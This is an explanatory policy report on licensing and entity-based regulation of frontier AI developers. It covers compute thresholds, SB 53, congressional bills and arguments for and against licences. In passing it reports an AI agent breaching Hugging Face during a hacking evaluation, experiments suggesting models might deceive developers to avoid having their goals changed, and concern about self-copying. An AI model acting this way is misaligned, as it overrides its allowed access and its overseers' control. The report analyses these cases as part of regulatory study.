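# Licensing and Entity-Based Regulation of Frontier AI Developers

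## What it means to regulate the developer rather than the model

Governments have begun to decide what rules to set for the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some rules apply to particular models, others to particular uses of AI, such as lending or hiring. Entity-based regulation applies to companies based on their characteristics, usually size or spending, and covers their conduct as a whole, from how they train models to who on their staff can copy those models. Licensing is among its most demanding forms. A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority that grants it can attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it.

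Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States, companies building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The science of testing what a model can do is young, so much of the argument about how to supervise these developers is about how much a regulator can decide about a company without relying on such tests.

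### Frontier models, compute and evaluations

Foundation models, such as the ones that power chatbots, are AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced of these models, but Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, distinguished two senses of the word. In the first, the frontier is the current cutting edge, so a model drops out as better ones arrive. In the second, it covers any model above a fixed level of risk, which over time will include models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the first sense was a more workable basis for law.

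Legislators have mostly settled for defining frontier models by a numerical threshold. SB 53, a California statute whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Because this threshold is fixed while computing gets cheaper, the Act also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

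That number is an amount of training compute, the total count of operations used to make a model. Engineers state it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and it does not measure speed. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the European Union's AI Act give companies two ways to estimate training compute.

A developer can count from the hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, follows the Commission's method:

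C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that peak the chips reach. The report uses 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second as the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 chip. Ten thousand B200s running at half their peak would need about 103 days to pass 10^26 operations.

Or a developer can count from the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard approximation

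C ≈ 6 × P × T

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and T the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processes in training. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model and four on the way back, when training corrects the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token.

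The hard part of measuring training compute is deciding which computing to count. Under the EU's AI Act, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains, the total includes all activities meant to improve a model before release, among them pre-training (the first long pass over text), fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic data for the model to learn from. California's SB 53 covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, makes it harder to decide what counts. The *Thomson* report includes 32 chips per stage used only to run the model that did the scoring, and SB 53's wording could be read to include or exclude them. The Commission concedes that compute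 is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

A model evaluation measures the model more directly, by testing what it can do or tends to do to gather evidence of risk. Testers might have a model try to break into a practice computer network, then compare its score with a level they have decided is worrying. These tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability.

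### Use, model and company

In early 2025, Texas considered HB 1709, a clear example of use-based regulation. The bill would have required businesses to write risk management plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system made decisions that materially affected someone's access to things like credit, insurance or a job. Banks and schools would have had duties under it even if they had built no AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose this approach for frontier risks, thought the wording loose enough to cover a small firm that only advertised a vacancy on social media.

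Model-based regulation starts from a property of the model. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to submit certain foundation models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, or up to 60 if extended, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

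In their sample wording for a rule that applies to the company, Ball and Ramakrishnan define a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The amount is only an illustration. American financial regulation has long worked similarly, placing heavier requirements on larger institutions. A rule about how the company screens its staff would apply directly to a risk such as an unvetted saboteur among them, which the Texas bill did not address and an NSA review of a finished model might never detect.

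### A law's trigger and its substance

The labels "model-based" and "entity-based" conflate two separate decisions. Legislators must choose a law's trigger, the test for whether its duties apply to a given company or model, and its substance, the duties themselves. They can use a model property as the trigger and still regulate the whole company.

SB 53 comes close to regulating the developer rather than the model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10^26 operations. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it becomes a "large frontier developer" and must write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it finds and limits catastrophic risk. Several parts of that framework concern the organization more than any one model, including the internal governance that makes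 sure people follow the framework and the protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them have the model. The framework must also cover internal deployment, the company's own use of its models, including ones it never releases.

The statute is still tied to its trigger, because the framework has to cover only the company's frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case that this limit could miss, in which a developer's strongest model contains no secret information about biological weapons, a much weaker model at the same company does, and the danger comes from using the two together.

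A law can also use a company-level trigger to impose duties about individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that any company above a spending threshold could be required to publish a specification of intended behaviour for each model it offers and keep it up to date. They like this approach partly because the law would no longer need to define when an altered model counts as a new one.

Bills in Congress now commonly combine compute thresholds with criteria based on the company. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would use a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers it covers, then sort them into tiers by revenue and AI spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

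A trigger can also miss the event that prompted the law. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of dangerous systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that their operators offer to others, and that earned at least $500 million in the prior year. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might well not have applied to it.

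### Licence, registration, certification, duty of care

People often conflate these four in public debate, though each gives a government quite different powers. American nuclear plants are an example of full licensing. Each site needs its own operating licence, which comes with continuous inspection, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators.

Registration is much less demanding than licensing, because a company only has to identify itself and file information, without needing approval. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, while its licences are for the outside organizations that check the developers. Registration can still be restrictive. Toner and Fist discussed a registry in which a model would need an entry before anyone could lawfully use, buy or sell it, much as a corporation must register in a state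 to do business there. This is close to licensing, except that their sketch doesn't give the regulator the power to refuse an entry.

Certification is a finding that a particular product meets a standard, and the usual comparison is the approval of a new drug. The American AI Security Act somewhat resembles certification, since a developer could generally release a model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, though, the developer could go ahead. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 instead set up voluntary access for government testers and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

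A general duty of care requires no prior approval. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", defined as certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages if a developer breached that duty and such a harm followed.

These tools differ in how much a government must know beforehand. Certifying a model requires some way of testing it. A court applying a duty of care can wait until the facts are known, but that does little to help if the harm is very large. For a licence, the knowledge needed depends on the conditions, which could include passing a particular evaluation or keeping the weights on a system that meets a particular security standard.

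### Why write rules before the tests are ready

In 2023 Toner and Fist thought it was too early to require model evaluations by law, because there was no agreed set of tests. They proposed that developers first report the tests they were already running and that regulators turn these into requirements over time. Rules to protect models from theft looked closer to ready, since software security already had standards a regulator could borrow.

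The problem has persisted through three more years of practice because the models have changed too. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), said that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful and that understanding why they act as they do is becoming more difficult. Her institute supports compulsory audits of all frontier developers, so she has a position to defend, but her complaint makes the auditors' job look harder, which is some reason to take it seriously.

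Dangerous behaviour may first appear during training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's abilities are hardest to determine then. They add that if a law's duties began only once a company had found a dangerous property, companies would have a reason not to look for one.

Outside checks on developers come in two kinds. A compliance audit establishes whether a company did what the rules, or its own framework, require, and an auditor can do much of this from records and interviews, with little testing. An adequacy assessment is a judgement of whether those rules and safeguards are good enough to control the risk. The FRONTIER Act provides for both. The largest developers it covers would face continuing assessment of whether their safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgement seems hard to reach without evidence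 about the model.

Regulating company conduct is still difficult, and it is not sufficient on its own. Toner and Fist listed licences to train frontier models among ideas that were not ready, partly because best practices in risk management were immature and partly because agencies lacked expertise. Both problems would affect a licence even if it required no model evaluations. A company can also follow its procedures faithfully and still release a dangerous model, which is roughly why Gottheimer wants the government to examine models before they reach users.

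### From the 2023 hearing to the 120th Congress

- **2023:** In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable models, and in September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework built around a licensing body.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047.
- **July 2025:** Ball and Ramakrishnan published their case for making the company the main object of regulation.
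- **September 2025 to mid-2026:** Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the milder successor to SB 1047, and New York and Illinois followed with frontier-safety laws of their own.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and on 23 July House members introduced both the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act.
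- **September 2026:** Six technology chief executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against its risks.
- **November 2026:** Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Representative Lori Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.
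- **January 2027:** The 120th Congress convenes with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and with no consensus yet on which of these ideas should become law.

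## Whether to require a licence at all

Licensing entered the congressional debate on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned three witnesses about AI (Hendrix, 2023, rush transcript). All three wanted new rules, but they disagreed about whether the rules should apply to companies, models or uses.

### Three witnesses

When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. The agency would adopt safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, and independent experts would audit the results. The licence seems to apply to the company, but keeping it would have depended almost entirely on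 model evaluations. Toner and Fist thought it was too early to require such evaluations by law.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind a licensing agency for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, and that the models of 2023 did not need one. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest and a capability threshold more accurate. His examples of worrying capabilities were changing a person's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents.

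Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted something closer to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A developer would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it before the product reached the general public. An agency would then monitor products and could recall them. Such a review would have to foresee what other people might build after a release, as Marcus's own example shows. He was worried about Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. People outside OpenAI built it a few weeks after the company released plug-ins for ChatGPT.

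Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for regulating uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones, backed by impact assessments. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked her whether the country needed an agency for AI, she said she didn't think so. On licences she conceded "some of them potentially, yes". She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine a specialised agency. She was firmer that Congress should not make people wait for a new body, because existing regulators already had authority over many of the harms. Senator Chris Coons answered that those regulators lacked both money and legal powers.

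The witnesses differed, but several senators supported the idea. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker as supporters of a new agency. Some of the doubts came from the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years. He said that Congress could create ten agencies, but that if they lacked scientific expertise, the companies "will run circles around 'em".

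### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework, a one-page outline with no bill attached, on 8 September 2023. It would have covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The same body would therefore have regulated both OpenAI and a small maker of face-matching software.

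To hold a licence under the framework, a company would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. Only the testing programme involved examining a model rather than how the company operated, and the senators set no result that a model had to reach. The oversight body would have been able to audit any company seeking a licence. A regulator could have run this scheme without testing any models itself, which makes it closer to entity-based regulation than Altman's version was.

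A drawback of that design is that a company with a thorough testing programme would have met the testing condition even if the results were alarming. The overseer could then have stopped the release only by using the risk-management condition to block it, and the outline does not make clear whether it had that power.

The same paragraph also requires companies to "register" and then sets "licensing requirements", without saying whether a company without a licence would be barred from training, release or both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, replied that the government would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wanted licensed firms to address. Its director had told the House that year that a new agency might be needed to license AI software. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the plan in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*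 but wanted specific criteria for which systems need a licence. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. The bill on the most powerful systems that he and Hawley introduced in September 2025 did not require a licence.

### How the licence dropped out of the bills

The next proposal, from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King in April 2024, included a narrower licence. According to AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a developer whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train would have needed a licence before releasing it. The overseer could have considered only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Licences would have come in tiers, so that a low-risk model could be released with open weights while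 a riskier one went only to vetted customers. Before release, developers would also have had to give the overseer advance notice of a training run and follow cybersecurity standards, but the licence was for the model, and neither duty required one.

By December 2024 the group's bill had replaced the licence with a veto. Under AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a developer would run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and send in the results. The evaluation would compare what a person could do with the model against what the same person could do without it. The office could then conduct a review of up to 90 days and prohibit release if the model posed risks that the developer had not sufficiently reduced. The bill did not require developers to wait for an answer, though the Secretary could have set timelines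 by regulation. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), proposed to bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over the code, training data and model weights on request. This resembles a licence because release is prohibited by default. But a developer could lift the ban just by cooperating, even if its model did not pass the tests.

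Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gave the department no power to regulate developers, but called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because developers would face a fine for withholding the information it demanded. The department would also have had to send Congress a plan within 360 days, based on the test data, with licensing requirements among the options. The two senators' 2025 bill reversed the order of their 2023 proposal, which put licensing first and made testing one condition of a licence.

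Neither bill became law. The 2024 bill expired when its Congress ended. The 2025 bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action after that.

Calls for licensing have returned outside Congress. In autumn 2026, the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argued that Anthropic and OpenAI should not sell shares to the public until Congress has enacted licensing, independent safety evaluation and liability. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a regulator with three tiers of licence, covering a model before, during and after its development.

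### What a licence would add

Compared with registration or liability, a licence shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Marcus's FDA analogy was apt because a drug company that submits no evidence gets no approval, however busy the agency is. Under the December 2024 bill, regulators would have had to act to stop a dangerous model, so an overworked office could have missed one.

The value of a licence depends on what the company has to prove. Perhaps no company can currently prove that a frontier model is safe, so a licence requiring that proof would act as a ban, or become a formality once the regulator started accepting weak evidence. A company can, however, prove that it keeps its model weights on a system that meets a set standard, or that it reports incidents on time. Aviation regulation uses both kinds of proof. Lawfare noted that the Federal Aviation Administration approves a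 new aeroplane before it flies, while separate rules govern who may fly it and how the owner maintains it.

Graham favoured a licence because an agency could take it away, and Altman agreed that an agency should have that power. Fines are a weak substitute for companies of this size. The 2024 bill capped its civil fine at $1 million a day, and the 2025 bill made the same sum a minimum. A year of fines at that rate would total $365 million, about 7 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

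A government does not strictly need a licensing system to withdraw permission, though. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is the best argument against requiring licences, since it gives the government the strongest sanction without making anyone ask for permission. But the government must show imminent danger to issue an emergency order. To suspend a licence, it would only have to show that the company had broken a condition, such as vetting the staff who can copy the weights, and it could do so months before any danger was imminent.

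The third advantage of licensing is that it applies before harm occurs. The Common Dreams piece argued that insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which may be impossible after a catastrophe. That seems right for the largest harms, where the victims' losses would exceed anything the company owns, but the argument is much weaker for ordinary harms. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework combined licensing with liability, and would have let private citizens sue AI companies for violations of privacy or civil rights.

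### Competition and open models

Altman himself told the Senate that regulation could place burdens on start-ups that OpenAI could handle and they could not. Marcus added that a regime might only look strict while keeping small competitors out. A company that calls for licensing and expects to get a licence has an obvious interest in the policy. Senator Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them.

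The usual reply to the worry that licensing favours incumbents is to set the threshold high. There are only five to ten American frontier developers, so a licence confined to them would not affect small firms for years. Delay is a stronger objection. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter essay, compares the danger to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, which amounts to a ban. Its test is whether a new lab can read the rules, budget for them and meet them before its money runs out. Licensing companies instead of models would reduce some of the delay, because the regulator would decide only when a company first applies and at renewal. But a newcomer would still have to wait if its licence depended on an outside assessor who was fully booked.

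Models with openly published weights are a harder case because nobody can recall the weights, so neither Marcus's recall power nor revocation would work. Both bills counted open-source release as deployment. The 2025 bill also defined a developer as anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A three-person firm that did this to a downloaded model would have had to join the Energy Department's programme or pay at least $1 million a day.

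Supporters can call this a drafting fault, and a trigger based on a company's spending would fix it. They can also point to the April 2024 tiers, which reserved a licence for low-risk open models. But such a tier requires someone to judge how risky the model is, so model evaluations are still needed. Conditions on the company can't replace them here, because the company gives up control over the model when it publishes the weights.

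### Political power and free speech

A government that can grant licences can also withhold them for bad reasons. It might delay the licence of a company that had criticised the president, or trade approval for favours. The December 2024 bill left room for such abuse but also included some safeguards. A presidential appointee would have decided on licences, and appeals would have gone to the Secretary of Commerce, in the same department. A first review, a second review and an appeal could each have taken 90 days, about nine months in all, which is a long time to hold back a model when better ones appear every few months. But the office would have had to explain any refusal, and it could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

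Narrow grounds for refusing a licence are probably the most useful protection. The 2025 bill lists a "significant erosion" of "healthy labor markets" among its adverse incidents, and it counts a model that behaves contrary to its instructions as a loss-of-control scenario. Those definitions did little harm in a testing programme that no model could fail, but as grounds for refusal they would let an official turn down nearly anything. A condition such as "report incidents within 15 days" gives an official much less room to act on a grudge. Who sits on the licensing body and how the industry might capture it also matter, but those questions are part of the choice of supervisor.

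A licence requirement may also conflict with the First Amendment, because American courts are most suspicious of speech rules that require permission before publishing. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects computer source code, but people do not write or read model weights as programmers do code, and courts have not settled whether publishing weights is speech. If it is, the case law undermines the main advantage of a licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board, the Supreme Court held that the censor bears the burden of proof and that the exhibitor is entitled to a prompt court decision.

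A licence requirement for releasing open weights would conflict directly with that rule. Requirements to secure a data centre, vet employees or report accidents look much more like ordinary regulation of business conduct, and a court would probably review them less strictly. This is a reason to attach the licence to the company's operations, whatever the state of model testing.

### Foreign developers and whether a licence could work

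Altman said the first danger of a new agency was that it could slow American industry while China advanced. Graham thought the scheme would never be quite right without doing something about China. The December 2024 bill partly addressed this concern by covering any model accessible to users in the United States, wherever its developer was based, so a foreign company selling a chatbot to Americans would have faced the same review. But no American licence requirement can reach a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights and has no American business. Altman thought the United States could use its influence over the supply of advanced chips to bring other countries into common standards.

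In a June 2023 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that licensing is neither feasible nor effective. The cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so a government would have to police more and more people to restrict that ability to licence holders. They also thought licensing would leave the economy dependent on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products.

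The 2024 bill gives some idea of what enforcement would involve. It required owners to report data centres with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second, about 44,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Such a site could reach the 10^26 threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or between 11 and 12 days at full speed. Something that big is hard to hide. But a site just under the limit, running at half its peak, would cross the same threshold in a little over three weeks without any duty to report. The bill's other check, on the identity of chip buyers and cloud customers, applied only to foreign ones. A regulator could close these gaps by lowering the limit, at the price of covering many data centres that never train a frontier model.

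None of that answers Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about falling costs, which is correct but incomplete. A licence for frontier developers can't permanently stop an ability from spreading, but it can lengthen the time between the first company reaching a dangerous ability and the hundredth. During that time, a theft or an accident would do the most damage at the first few companies. Whether the delay justifies the burden of licensing depends on how quickly the ability spreads, which nobody at the 2023 hearing estimated.

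Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues made a more general criticism in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), which assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argued that a rule may not fit the harm that prompted it, and that the goals lawmakers combine in one rule may conflict. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline is open to both criticisms, since it put facial recognition and GPT-4 under one licence and asked the same body to track the effects of AI on jobs. The later bills are less open to them because they list few risks or, in the case of the 2025 bill, because failing a test had no consequence.

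The other half of their criticism, that there was no technical consensus on the standards a regulator would apply, has held up better. Three years later, Lorica (2026), a self-described sceptic of new rules, considered requiring companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build successors. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, he called the idea more practical than a pause but asked who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. Supporters of licensing have no good answer if a licence depends on a model's safety, but if it depends on a company's conduct, they can start from security standards and audit practice in other industries.

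### Who has changed position

Altman has changed his position the most. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 request for a licensing agency with his Senate testimony in May 2025, when he urged the country to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". In September 2026 he agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers should slow down. That falls well short of renewing his request for licensing, and OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act, which would not require developers to hold a licence.

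Hawley and Blumenthal have also changed position, from proposing a licence to proposing a testing programme that might one day recommend licences. Montgomery changed position on the agency within a single morning.

President Trump answered the September calls for restraint by writing that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Lorica prefers to apply existing law sector by sector, much as Montgomery had proposed.

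Supporters of federal rules now mostly agree on measures short of a licence. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told an audience in September that disclosure, transparency and third-party audits already had support from both the large developers and the safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Gottheimer is a partial exception because he considers third-party audits inadequate on their own, but even his bill would let a company build and run the most advanced models without a licence.

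## Deciding which developers are covered

A law on frontier AI, whether it requires a licence or only a published safety plan, must define which developers it covers. Most legislators have based that definition on training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base it on the company's spending instead, so that an official could identify the covered companies from their accounts, without testing a model or counting the operations used to train it.

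### Why training compute is a weakening guide

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws routinely use proxies, but they object to training compute as a proxy because it explains less and less of what a model can do. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, and most supporters of California's SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

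In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. Its gains came from heavy reinforcement learning and from inference compute, the computing it used on each answer. The same model does better on many tasks when it runs longer, so a company with more chips can get better results from it without further training. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and a few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either small model used as many as 10^26 operations in training.

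Some of this criticism applies more to older counting rules than to current ones. When compute thresholds first appeared, pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, used about 99 per cent of a model's training compute. By 2025 observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to grow. SB 53 counts that later training. But none of the laws and bills discussed below counts inference compute, which is the larger gap.

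Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why regulators liked training compute as a measure. Big training runs needed scarce chips and electricity, which a government could track, and their results were roughly predictable. He wrote amid disputed reports that bigger runs were bringing smaller gains, and he expected many more companies to reach the frontier if those reports were right. That would also be a problem for a spending trigger, which depends on the frontier staying expensive.

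Ball and Ramakrishnan also list things that a statute would have to decide whether to count, beyond the synthetic data already mentioned. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved copy. Suppose a run needs 9.5 × 10^25 operations from start to finish, and failures force the company to repeat a tenth of the work. It has then used

9.5 × 10^25 × 1.1 = 1.045 × 10^26

operations, which is over the line only if repeated work counts. The same uncertainty applies to experiments that yield nothing and to models that keep learning after release. Automated research is harder still. A covered model might discover a more efficient design, and the company might use it to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to say whether the successor inherits its parent's status, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work.

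States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in New York but not in Illinois. Companies would have an incentive to stay just under the threshold, which would give regulators a reason to spend their time auditing training logs.

Bullock and colleagues (2024) argue for a compute threshold in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. A company can measure compute and estimate it before a training run, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Bullock and colleagues concede that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that people tend to game any measure once it becomes a target. The difficulties in counting compute matter less than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, because a developer training at several times the threshold is covered however it counts a restarted run. Their point about small reasoning models is more serious,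 because no counting rule would cover those models.

### Triggers based on dangerous abilities

One alternative is to cover any developer whose model can do something dangerous. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that Congress should have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, define the frontier by the capabilities that create the risks and update the definition regularly.

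Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that people still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. For example, some experiments suggest that a model might deceive its developers to avoid having its goals changed, but researchers dispute how well these experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan also regard gathering evidence as the main purpose of regulating frontier AI at this stage, and a law that waited until these disagreements were settled would come too late to help settle them.

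Such a trigger would also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous properties. This could greatly reduce what the public knows about these risks, because much of that knowledge comes from developers.

The strength of that objection depends on what else is in the law. A company already covered because of its spending can't escape coverage by skipping a test. The EU's AI Act works partly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The incentive to avoid testing then affects only developers below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves allow, in a note, that a cautious trigger for systems that clearly show highly dangerous abilities might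 be reasonable, and it probably is as an additional way to cover developers.

### Risks that are not properties of a model

Some dangers come from how a company operates. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, so that a foreign government steals it and builds strong models. A rule about models would not apply to the theft. Lawmakers also could not easily list the dangerous algorithms, because the list might give secrets away. In another of their examples, a developer quietly abolishes an internal body meant to prevent such failures.

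Combinations of models raise a similar problem. A developer can run hundreds of small models in parallel, each well under any threshold, and the group may be no safer than one large model. A developer might also use a model privately to trade in financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the developer's staff, strategies and other software.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI regulation with how the United States regulates drugs and banks. A manufacturer's actions after a drug leaves the factory rarely make that drug more dangerous, so regulators can approve each product. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of the law applies to the bank itself. A frontier model used by hundreds of millions of people constantly faces new attacks, so the company has to keep monitoring it to keep it safe.

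These are good arguments for company-wide duties, but weaker ones for a spending trigger. A law can also impose company-wide duties on developers that cross a compute threshold, as SB 53 partly does. Ball and Ramakrishnan call that combination a sensible intermediate step, though one that keeps some of the drawbacks of counting compute.

### A billion dollars a year

Their sample clause sets an illustrative threshold of $1 billion in spending a year. It counts spending on any activity intended to build advanced models trained on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human reasoning. A legislature could instead count only spending on computing.

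The clause would be easy to explain to a legislator who knows nothing about machine learning. It would exclude start-ups and direct a regulator's few experts to the companies that matter most. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to need updating less often, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology.

Spending can be hard to measure too. A company might spend $1.6 billion a year on data centres that both train new models and serve customers. If it assigned 60 per cent of that cost to research, the total would be $960 million and the company would be exempt. At 65 per cent, the total would be $1.04 billion and the company would be covered. Whether a company "plans to spend" enough to be covered depends on its own budget, which outsiders may never see. Still, accountants and tax authorities routinely divide shared costs, and have far more practice at it than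 any agency has at auditing a training run.

### The tests in current laws and bills

The table sets out who is covered under each measure. "Affiliates" are companies linked by common control.

| Measure | Test of the model | Test of the company | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | "Large" if revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
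| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | With affiliates, over 36 months: "large" above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending; "very large" above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |
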